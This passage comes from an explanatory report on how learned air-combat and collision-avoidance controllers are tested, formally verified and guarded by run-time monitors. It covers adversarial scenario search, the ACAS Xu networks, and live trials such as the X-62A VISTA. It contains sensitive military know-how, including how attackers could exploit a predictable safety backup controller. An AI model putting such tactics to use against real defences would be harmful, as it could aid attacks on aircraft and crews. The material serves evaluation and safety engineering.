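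Researchers have used the method to test automated cars. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the method gives statistically meaningful risk estimates with far fewer simulated miles.

In combat, p is the least certain part of the estimate because nobody knows how often an enemy will choose a double flank. If the enemy chose it in one fight out of ten instead of one in 1,000, the failure rate would be 8 per cent. Testers should therefore separately report the 80 per cent loss rate in double flanks, which does not depend on how often they occur. The estimated overall failure rate will also be too low if q leaves out a type of scenario in which the defender fails.

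### Finding different failures

A search that only tries to cause failures may keep finding the same one. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the simulator to choose which tests to run. In a simulated driving task, one version of its search found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 of them were exact repeats. A simpler method that ranked candidate tests by the model's predictions of danger found about three times as many different failures.

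Testers can also reward variety directly. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) searched for scenarios that were both likely to cause failure and different from each other. Their method found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures in a self-driving agent and 40 per cent more in a parking agent than an earlier tool that looked only for failures.

Both studies tested single agents. The most relevant example for several opponents comes from simulated football. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied a method called MADRID to TiZero, a learned system that controls ten players in an eleven-a-side game while the game's software controls the goalkeeper. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and had clearly beaten earlier methods.

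A scenario in MADRID consists of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID stores the scenarios on a map that divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. The map has a separate layer for each of 51 reference policies, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three hand-written bots. The search works as follows:

1. Fill some of the cells with random scenarios.
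2. Pick a stored scenario and its reference policy, and shift the players and ball slightly at random.
3. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from the new positions, then let TiZero play against itself from the same positions.
4. Calculate TiZero's regret, which is how much better the reference policy did, averaged over four repetitions.
5. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the scenario already there.

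The formula for regret is

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. Each trial lasts at most 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

Regret helps testers distinguish a weak policy from an unwinnable fight, which they could not do from the outnumbered marines' win rates. If a position is hopeless, the reference policy loses too and regret stays low. High regret means that another policy did better than TiZero from the same position, so TiZero could have done better.

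In about 90 per cent of the scenarios that MADRID collected, a supposedly weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time. But in randomly chosen scenarios, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average. Random testing would therefore have supported TiZero's reputation and missed these weaknesses.

The collected failures were also varied. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to stop an opponent who walked slowly past three defenders. In one scenario, the player with the ball ran back and forth without making progress.

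To find out why the search worked, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version that kept the map but drew new random scenarios instead of altering stored ones. This version did about as well as the original at first but then fell behind, evidently because small changes to scenarios that exposed weaknesses uncovered worse ones.

### How far to trust the map

The search deliberately collected scenarios in which TiZero did badly, so the 90 per cent figure is not a failure rate. Luck probably also inflated some of the stored regrets. Suppose two policies each score in half their trials from some position and never concede. With four repetitions each, the reference policy would still appear better by at least 0.75 about 3.5 per cent of the time. A search that tries thousands of scenarios and keeps those with the highest regrets will collect some of these flukes. Testers can remove them by replaying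 every stored scenario with new random numbers.

MADRID also can't detect a mistake that TiZero shares with all 51 reference policies, 48 of which came from the same training as TiZero. The true regret may be higher than the estimate as a result. The search also doesn't train new opponents. A pair of attackers that had learned to exploit the defender together could do more damage from the same starting positions.

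Even a search designed for variety can miss failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared several methods on single agents, with 10,000 test cases each. A search of the same general type as MADRID found many failures but concentrated on a few areas. In a pole-balancing task, it missed one group of failures, and more test cases hardly helped. Testers should reserve some of their test cases for scenarios spread evenly across the space.

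MADRID is also slow. Its runs take about eight and a half days on one graphics processor, and runs in a simulator with radar and missiles could take much longer.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), the doctoral thesis that includes MADRID, uses a small example to show why testers should search scenarios and opponents together. The example lists an agent's regret for each combination of four environments and three opponents. The third environment has the highest average regret of the environments, at 0.4, and opponent C has the highest of the opponents, at 0.35. A tester who used these averages to choose the environment and opponent separately would pick that pair, where regret is 0.4. The worst combination is the first environment with opponent A, where regret is 0.6. The first environment has a lower average than the third because the agent has little trouble there against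 the other two opponents.

The thesis uses this idea in a training method called MAESTRO, which keeps past versions of the agent as opponents and stores the hardest environments for each one. In a laser-tag game and a car race, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained with several other methods. Both games had only two players, so the results don't show how well the method would work against several adversaries.

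### One bad driver and two learned cars

A driving study shows that an adversary can also expose weaknesses in a policy it never trained against. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained two cars to cross a simulated T-junction. They then trained an adversarial car against one of the two and tested the adversary with both on the road.

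One version of the adversary earned reward for collisions and for leaving the road, and the other only for leaving the road. Surprisingly, the second did more damage. The error rates below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over 50 test runs.

| Error | Car | No adversary | Adversary rewarded for leaving the road | After retraining against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a car | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
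| Collision with a car | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Steering off the road | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Steering off the road | 2 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The learned cars hit each other as well as the adversary. The runs without an adversary had no ordinary third car in its place, so some of the increase may come from the extra traffic. The two learned cars had also trained together, which may explain why the same adversary worked against both. After retraining the cars, Sharif and Marijan tested them against the same adversary used in retraining. As with KataGo, a newly trained adversary might have found other faults.

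Retraining against the adversary that sought collisions was much less useful. Both cars hit other cars more often afterward, so an adversary that exposes faults isn't necessarily a good one to train against.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search can exploit errors in the simulator as well as weaknesses in the agent. For instance, if simulated missiles turn too tightly, trained attackers may learn to fire shots that would miss in reality. A more thorough search is more likely to find such errors.

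Lee and colleagues found both real and doubtful failures. The conflicting messages among three aircraft came from a design problem, which the developers confirmed. In other simulated encounters, a pilot suddenly flew towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots get a traffic alert before this point, but the simulator did not model its effect on them, so these failures are even less likely in reality than in the model. In another case, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. Football scenarios with players in random positions raise the same doubt.

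The opposite error is more dangerous, because a simulator can't reveal failures that depend on something it leaves out. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the test pilot Gregory Search describes the VISTA, an F-16 that learned software has flown in live air combat trials. The software received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. In operation, it would have to work out that state from sensors that produce megabits of data per second, raise false alarms and sometimes lose their target. Even the real flights therefore could not show how the software would perform when its radar lost one of two attackers.

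Testers can check a simulated failure in several ways. They can replay it with new random numbers and small changes to drag, missile range or radar noise. A failure that disappears when drag changes by 1 per cent is probably too fragile for an enemy to rely on. They can start the fight earlier to see whether the attackers can reach the dangerous positions. They can also repeat the fight in a second simulator, preferably one built by a different team, since simulators that share code may share errors. Experienced pilots can judge whether an enemy could fly the manoeuvre.

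Passing these checks makes a failure more credible, but testers can learn how often the simulator is right only by comparing it with real flights. Such comparisons seem scarce in the public literature on air combat.

### A test plan for one defender and two attackers

Recent studies of these search methods mostly involve walking robots, parking and driving, and published applications to air combat or drone teams seem rare. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) still lists adversarial testing as something for the defence sector to establish in 2026 and 2027, and places validation under realistic operational conditions in 2029 and 2030.

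*Analyzing RL Agent Competency in Air Combat* (Hasanzade, Saldiran and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple test that puts identical agents in symmetrical positions, where neither should have an advantage. If one does better, training may have left gaps. For a lone defender, testers could mirror the attackers' positions from left to right, or swap the labels of two identical attackers. Neither change should affect the defender's chance of survival.

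The plan below starts with this test. It assumes the engineers have frozen the defender's policy and that a failure means losing the defender. The numbers of fights are only examples.

| Step | What the testers do | What this would establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symmetry | Run 1,000 fights, then repeat them with the positions mirrored and the attackers' labels swapped | Whether survival depends on things that should not matter |
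| 2. Grid | Run all 5,050 combinations of scripted attackers 20 times each | Which of these combinations are dangerous |
| 3. Random sample | Run 1,000 fights from the mix of attacks that the air force expects | The average survival rate for that mix, to within about 3 points |
| 4. Stress test | Search for the likeliest harmful combinations of radar noise, lost data and equipment faults | That particular failures exist, and which are likeliest under the noise model |
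| 5. Trained pairs | Train several pairs of attackers together, with and without a radio link, from many starting positions | An upper limit on the defender's worst-case value |
| 6. Cross-check | Repeat the worst failures with small changes and in a second simulator | Which failures are likely to be real |

Step 2 takes 101,000 fights, or about 17 hours on 100 processors if each fight lasts a minute. It would almost certainly expose a combination in which the defender loses half the time, but one in which the defender loses only 5 per cent of the time would have a 36 per cent chance of showing no losses.

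For step 5, testers could borrow MADRID's map and use the angle between the two attackers and the time between their arrivals as its axes. A pincer attack would then have its own place on the map, so the search could not fill the collection with only head-on attacks. Earlier versions of the defender and a hand-written policy could serve as reference policies. If any of them survives where the defender dies, the engineers have a flaw to fix. If every policy dies, the position may be hopeless, and it might be better to keep the defender out of it.

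Testers would then run 1,000 new fights against the most damaging pair. If the defender survived 400 of them, the testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that its worst-case value in this simulator is at most about 43 per cent. Guaranteeing a minimum for that value would require a proof, which is possible only for some properties of the system.

The failures that remain after step 6 are good candidates for the few live trials an air force can afford. If the engineers retrain the defender to fix these failures, testers have to repeat the whole plan, including training new attackers in step 5.

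## What can be proved about a learned controller, and what can be enforced while it runs?

A proof can cover every situation in a stated set, including those that nobody thought to test in simulated fights. If engineers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, they can add a simpler system that overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit.

### Proving a property of one decision

To verify a neural network formally, engineers specify a region of inputs and an output that the network must never produce there. A program then tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output. The program may find a proof, find an input that does produce the output, or run out of time.

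Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate the calculation with a tiny network for a drone. Its inputs are the distance x to another aircraft and the angle y from which that aircraft approaches. Its output is a steering angle:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 3y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y)

steering angle = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x lies between 4 and 6, y lies between 1 and 5, and any steering angle above 20 is unsafe. Then h₁ lies between 11 and 27, and h₂ lies between 5 and 11. The steering angle is h₁ − h₂, so these ranges alone place it between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. Because 22 is over the limit, the calculation does not prove that the steering angle is safe. But the angle can never be 22, because h₁ is 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and h₂ is 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1.

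The program can get a tighter bound by keeping the formulas instead of the ranges. Both sums are always positive here, so the steering angle is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Alternatively, it can split the region at y = 3 and repeat the simple calculation on each part, which gives 2 to 16 when y is between 1 and 3, and 6 to 20 when y is between 3 and 5. Either method proves that the network stays within the limit.

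Larger networks are much harder to verify. The ReLU function, max(0, ·), follows one formula when its input is positive and another when it is negative. If the input could be either, the program may have to check each case separately. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the general problem is NP-complete and therefore hard in the worst case. In practice, though, good bounds on the inputs determine which formula applies to most neurons, so the program doesn't have to check both cases for them.

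### The collision-avoidance networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its original lookup table took more than 2 GB, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance to one other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

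Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. For example, they proved for 42 networks that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. For another property, they found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault already seen in simulations. Some proofs were slow. Proving one property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

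The results also show how hard it is to write a good specification, even for networks with five inputs. One property required that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory.

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

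The size of the input region can matter more than the size of the network. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of the competition's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each property covered only limited changes to the pixels of a single image. Other questions covered every state of a simple control system within set bounds. These systems had two to six state variables, and their networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In a further set of questions, about the stability of a small simulated drone with six variables, only two of the 13 tools proved anything.

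Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the overall winner, received penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with each positive answer. A separate program could then check the proof, so an air force would not have to trust the tool that produced it.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

A sensible turn now does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other a minute later. As *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains, a safety proof has to include the dynamics, meaning how the aircraft move after each decision. Reachability analysis does this by following a whole set of situations through time:

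1. Start with a set of possible states, such as every encounter in which the intruder is 9 to 10 km away.
2. Bound the network's outputs to find every advisory it might issue in that set.
3. Calculate all the states that could follow one time step later.
4. Check whether any of them is a collision. If none is, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The exact set soon becomes complicated in shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger one. If the enclosure contains no collision, the system is safe, but any collision it does contain may exist only in the extra space.

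This extra space grows over time. If each step makes the enclosure 5 per cent too wide and the errors multiply, it is 1.6 times too wide after 10 steps and about 130 times too wide after 100. A wider set also leaves more advisories possible. With five possible advisories at every step, there are almost ten million sequences after ten steps. The program can split the set into smaller pieces to get tighter bounds, but it must then follow many more pieces.

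Results so far are mixed, even for a single intruder. The 2019 study proved the safety of two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks always prevent a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backward from collisions and found starting positions that lead to them, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight. Current tools can settle every competition question about single decisions by these networks, but those answers do not rule out collisions.

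Each added aircraft makes the analysis harder. In a flat encounter with one intruder, the network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds. Each additional intruder adds four quantities: its distance, direction, heading and speed. In the last column below, each quantity is divided into 20 intervals.

| Intruders | Quantities | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 9 | 512 billion |
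| 3 | 13 | 8 · 10¹⁶ |

Good tools need far fewer pieces than this because they do not check a uniform grid. But two intruders in a flat world involve more quantities than the largest system in the competition's whole-state questions. A real fight adds height, climb angle and every missile in flight.

### Several intruders, none of them hostile

Each ACAS Xu network has inputs for only one intruder, so a system that faces several has to combine separate results. A common method is to score every manoeuvre against each intruder alone, then add up the scores or use the worst one. The exact calculation does not scale well to several aircraft, so Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2012) compared several such approximations in *Decomposition Methods for Optimized Collision Avoidance with Multiple Threats*.

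In an invented example of what can go wrong, intruder 1 approaches an aircraft from the left and intruder 2 from the right. Each score is the chance of colliding with one intruder if the aircraft makes a given manoeuvre now and reacts as well as possible afterwards.

| Manoeuvre | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fly straight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
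| Turn right | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Climb | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Both rules select flying straight. But the score of 0.05 against intruder 1 depends on the aircraft still being able to turn right later, and the score against intruder 2 depends on it still being able to turn left. If both intruders keep coming, each blocks the turn that would avoid the other. Climbing at once might be much safer, but no combination of these scores would show that.

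Pairwise coordination caused the three-aircraft failure that Lee and colleagues found in realistic simulations of ACAS X. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a network to correct an existing method in traffic so dense that traditional systems fail. The corrected system handled traffic more efficiently and remained very safe in simulation, but the network is another learned component that engineers would have to verify.

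The intruders in this research are ordinary air traffic, with or without collision-avoidance equipment, and none is trying to hit anyone. A proof about a single decision still holds if the intruder is hostile, because it covers every input in the region. A proof about a whole encounter depends on assumptions about how the intruder moves. If it assumes that the intruder flies straight, it doesn't cover a pilot who turns toward the defender after every evasive turn. In the simple pursuit model, a faster pursuer always catches its target in open space, so there would be no safe policy to verify.

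### Certificates against small disturbances

Other guarantees cover small errors in what a policy observes. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an observation, adds random noise to each one, and runs the policy on all of them. The smoothed policy takes the most frequent action. If that action comes up with probability p, no disturbance smaller than R can change it, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

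Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.90, R is about 0.13. The program has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applies this method to four cooperating agents that cross an 8 × 8 grid without blocking each other. There is no opponent on the grid, and the attacker can only alter the agents' observations, by up to a fixed amount. An ordinary policy got 95.8 per cent of the agents to their goals without an attack, but only 2.5 per cent under the most damaging of 21 attack settings. Training against such attacks raised the worst result to 77.5 per cent, with almost no loss of performance in normal conditions.

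The certificate does not guarantee this improvement, because it covers only disturbances much smaller than the attacks. The average certified radius for the improved policy was 0.141, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an observation. Changing all 75 numbers in an observation by 0.20, which is within the range of the attacks, gives a disturbance of 0.20 · √75 ≈ 1.73, about twelve times that radius. Hiding a single obstacle changes one number from 1 to 0, a disturbance of size 1.

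The certificate also applies only to the smoothed policy. Smoothing reduced success without an attack to about 65 per cent, so Ahmed recommends deploying the ordinary policy and treats the certificate as a check on training. A larger radius did not mean a better policy, since the version with the largest radius, 0.207, succeeded only 57.5 per cent of the time in normal conditions.

Even a much larger certified radius would not protect a defender from new tactics. If attacker 2 moves round to the flank, the defender's observation changes a great deal, and the change is real rather than a sensor error that can be bounded. A certificate also shows only that an action is stable, not that it is right. A policy that ignores attacker 2 in every noisy copy of the radar picture gets a large certified radius for a potentially fatal decision.

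### Overriding the policy in flight

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove that the learned policy is safe. A monitor checks the aircraft's state and the policy's proposed action. If the aircraft is at risk of breaking a safety limit, a switching rule gives control to a trusted backup controller. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the principle, which is to verify the simple parts thoroughly and let the complicated part run whenever it is safe.

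The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. For an aircraft diving toward flat ground, the height that it needs to recover is approximately

height = V · sin γ · t + (V² / a) · (1 − cos γ)

where V is its speed, γ the angle of the dive, t the delay before it starts to pull up, and a the net acceleration that bends its path upward. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with a one-second delay and a net acceleration of 4 g, the aircraft needs 125 + 213 = 338 metres. The monitor can let the policy do anything it likes above this height plus a safety margin.

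The US Air Force has used this approach in F-16s since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. The same method can protect a learned policy. Engineers also put safety limits around the software that flew the X-62A VISTA.

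The system's designers prioritized avoiding needless takeovers. In combat, a defender flying low to avoid radar could be shot down if a cautious monitor made it climb. The protection also depends on accurate maps and sensors, which engineers have to verify separately.

### When no safe action exists

A control barrier function intervenes more gradually than a sudden switch. Let h be the defender's distance to an attacker minus the smallest distance that engineers consider safe. The defender is safe as long as h is not negative. The software permits only actions that satisfy

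dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. As the margin shrinks, the rule allows it to shrink only more slowly, so it never falls below zero. Among the permitted actions, the software picks the one closest to what the learned policy proposed.

Suppose the smallest safe distance is 1 km, α is 0.1 per second, and an attacker 3 km away flies straight at the defender at 300 metres per second. The margin is 2,000 metres, so it may shrink by at most 200 metres per second. The defender must therefore fly away from the attacker at at least 100 metres per second, which is easy for a fighter.

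If a second attacker approaches in the same way from the opposite side, the defender also has to fly away from that one at 100 metres per second. Each condition works for one attacker, but no velocity satisfies both. In this example, the conflict arises whenever both attackers are within 4 km of the defender, no matter how fast the defender is. Doubling α would only delay the conflict until they are 2.5 km away. Teams of cooperating robots can avoid many such conflicts because every robot does part of the avoiding, but hostile aircraft make avoidance harder.

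When the rule permits no action, the guarantee no longer applies, but the defender may still survive because the rule is stricter than survival requires. The software still has to choose an action, so engineers can rank the limits in advance. For example, they could treat the ground as an absolute limit and let the software violate the distance limits by as little as possible.

It would be better to avoid such situations altogether, but the monitor would then need to know every state from which the attackers can jointly force a conflict. Engineers can calculate these states by treating the attackers as a single opponent, but this calculation, like reachability analysis, becomes harder as the number of quantities grows.

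### Safety limits and combat success

Engineers can express a minimum height as a condition on a few measured quantities, and an undamaged aircraft can stay above it whatever the attackers do. Engineers can also enforce a geographic boundary, or keep weapons locked until a person authorises their use.

Whether a policy wins depends on its opponents, so proving that it will win would require a lower bound on its worst-case value. There may be no policy that guarantees a win against two capable attackers, in which case no such proof is possible.

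Correct target choice has no complete specification to verify a network against, because nobody can define a region of radar or camera inputs that contains every enemy aircraft and no airliners. A monitor could block shots at aircraft that answer an identification signal correctly, but an aircraft that does not answer may be a friend with a broken transponder. At present, engineers can prove or enforce some safety limits, but evidence that a policy will win or choose the right target has to come from tests.

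Safety limits can also make it harder for the defender to win. A backup controller is a fixed and often very simple policy, so an enemy can learn to predict it. For example, two attackers could force the defender down toward its minimum height and wait above for the automatic pull-up. Testers should therefore train attackers against the aircraft with its run-time assurance switched on.

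## How do armed forces test learned systems in practice?

Armed forces test learned systems first in simulation, then on a real aircraft with a safety pilot on board, and later on uncrewed aircraft and in exercises. In the best-documented US tests up to the start of December 2026, the software had faced at most one real aircraft at a time.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Between simulation and flight, engineers usually run hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft. These tests can reveal, for example, that a network runs too slowly on that computer.

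The first flights don't need real opponents either. In a live-virtual-constructive test, real aircraft share a scenario with people in simulators ("virtual") and computer-generated aircraft ("constructive"). The US Navy ran such a test in December 2025. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), two real target drones, directed by a virtual F/A-18 fighter, defended patrol areas against two simulated adversary aircraft. The drones ran Hivemind, software by the US company Shield AI. NAVAIR reports that they responded according to their mission tasking, but gives no win rate and does not say how the adversaries behaved.

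Flying a real aircraft against simulated attackers seems a good way to test a lone defender against several attackers. The aircraft can face five of them with no risk of collision, and testers can load the most damaging attackers they have trained. However, a real radar can't detect a simulated attacker, so the simulator has to supply the radar data. The test covers the real aircraft's flight dynamics, computers and radio links, but any errors in the sensor model remain.

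New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends such simplifications on the grounds that engineers need to isolate one problem at a time. That is reasonable, but passing several simplified tests doesn't show that software can handle their conditions combined. For example, software that passes one test with a real sensor and a single target, and another with simulated data and two opponents, could still fail against two real opponents if its sensor loses one of them whenever they fly close together.

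The step from hardware-in-the-loop testing to flight can be very short. *Mission autonomy software flown on autonomous testbed by Northrop Grumman, Shield AI* (Taylor, March 2026) reports Northrop Grumman's claim that Hivemind moved to flight on its test aircraft after one day of testing. This is good evidence that engineers can connect the software to a new aircraft quickly. But a day is far too short to search thoroughly for weaknesses, so most evidence about tactics would have to come from earlier simulations.

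### One against one

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020 to prepare for live flights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator and the agent that Lockheed Martin entered. The agent received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health without sensor noise. It beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0 and placed second of eight teams in the tournament.

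To do damage, an aircraft had to keep its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The opponent then lost health at a rate of

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The rate is 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet, so the attacker has to hold its aim four times as long at the greater distance. While aiming, it follows a fairly predictable path, which would give a second opponent an excellent chance to attack. The trials had no second opponent, so the agents could not learn to break off in time.

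The live flights that followed used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) dates the first dogfight between a human pilot and AI software to 2023. The AI flew against a single crewed F-16. *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, gives a total of 21 test flights, with the aircraft closing to about 600 metres at a combined speed of roughly 1,900 km/h. US officials declined to say who won. In 2024 the X-62A carried the Secretary of the Air Force while pursuing another crewed jet, according to Copp's *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024).

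These flights showed that learned software could fly a real fighter close to another one, but they were a much weaker test of its tactics under uncertainty. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then a DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations, not live sensors.

### Live sensor data

In April 2026, the X-62A flew with live data from an infrared sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that its software used this data to intercept a real T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin made the results public only in August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*).

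An infrared sensor of this type emits no signal of its own, so it measures direction well but distance only indirectly. The aircraft therefore had less complete information than the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials. It had only one target to follow. With two targets, the software would have to match each detection to an aircraft, and it could confuse the two when their paths crossed.

An intercept is also much easier than a fight. The software flew the X-62A into a position from which a fighter could attack. Lockheed Martin doesn't say whether the T-38 tried to escape, or how many attempts failed. Even if all 27 attempts were independent and succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 299 intercepts without a failure, or about 89 flights at the same pace. The company calls the software an AI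 agent but doesn't say whether it learned its behaviour.

The Test Pilot School flew a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. According to Kohler's article for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the programme put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested rules that stop the software from breaking limits set by the user, a form of run-time assurance. The article mentions no opponent and gives no results. Data on how often the rules intervened would be useful, because frequent interventions during ordinary flying would suggest many more in a fight against two attackers.

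In July, DARPA and the Air Force flew AI software on an F-16 from a different programme, VENOM, which adds an autonomy kit to ordinary F-16s without changing their original software. A test pilot took off, handed over control, and took it back to land. DARPA (2026) mentions no opponent. The purpose was to prepare a small fleet of test aircraft with the same sensors as operational fighters. Valpiani said all earlier research by DARPA and the Air Force had replaced part of a human pilot's experience with simulation. The HAVE HEAT flights, which were not yet public, had already reduced this reliance on simulation.

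### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered the first production aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It plans to buy more than 150 by 2030, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

Shield AI's Hivemind software first flew on a YFQ-44A in February. The company's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) presents the flight as a test of whether the software worked with the aircraft. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes the company's autumn statement that, within three weeks, Hivemind had carried out directives from an F-22 pilot in flight and enabled several uncrewed aircraft to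 practise tactics together.

The second of these flights took place on 26 October. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that the aircraft flew in formation and carried out tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Shield AI did not give the number or model of the aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, writes that they were two FQ-44As. None of these reports gives the number of opponents or says whether any were real aircraft.

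It is also unclear how much of Hivemind was learned, because Shield AI has not said which parts came from training, and hand-written rules can hold a formation or fly a planned manoeuvre. The company does have experience with reinforcement learning, since in 2021 it bought Heron Systems, whose learned agent had won the AlphaDogfight Trials.

After two jet drones manoeuvred together in a 2024 test, Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng said that the algorithms were not limited to two aircraft and that there could have been 32. The software may be able to run on that many, but that isn't evidence that the tactics would work. In the Swiss simulations, the same commander won fewer of its fights and drew far more as teams grew from three to fifteen.

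The programme has also fired missiles at digital targets, one from a YFQ-44A in July and one from a YFQ-42A in November. These shots tested whether the missile left the aircraft safely and whether the onboard systems worked together. They could not test whether the software would pick the right aircraft out of several, because there was no real target in the sky.

| Test | Opponents | Reported by | Was the software learned? |
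|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020 | One at a time, simulated | Pope and colleagues | Yes, for Lockheed Martin's agent |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | One real F-16 | The Aviationist, Soha | Yes |
| Navy drones, December 2025 | Two, simulated | NAVAIR | Not stated |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | One real T-38, as a target | Lockheed Martin, Kohler | Not stated |
| HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | None mentioned | Kohler | Not stated |
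| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None mentioned | DARPA | Probably, since the programme trains its agents in simulation |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation, October 2026 | Not stated | Shield AI, through Stassis and others | Not stated |
| Missile shots, July and November 2026 | A digital target | DefenseScoop | Not stated |

Most of these accounts come from the organisations that built the software or paid for it. They are probably reliable about what flew and when, but are a poor guide to how often things went wrong, because a company has little reason to publish its failures.

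Both models of aircraft were due to take part in Emerald Flag, an Air Force exercise, in December 2026. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss the test plans beforehand and would release only limited details afterwards. Secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could use a list of failures, but it means outsiders may never learn whether the aircraft faced several opponents at once.

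### The planned ladder to four against four

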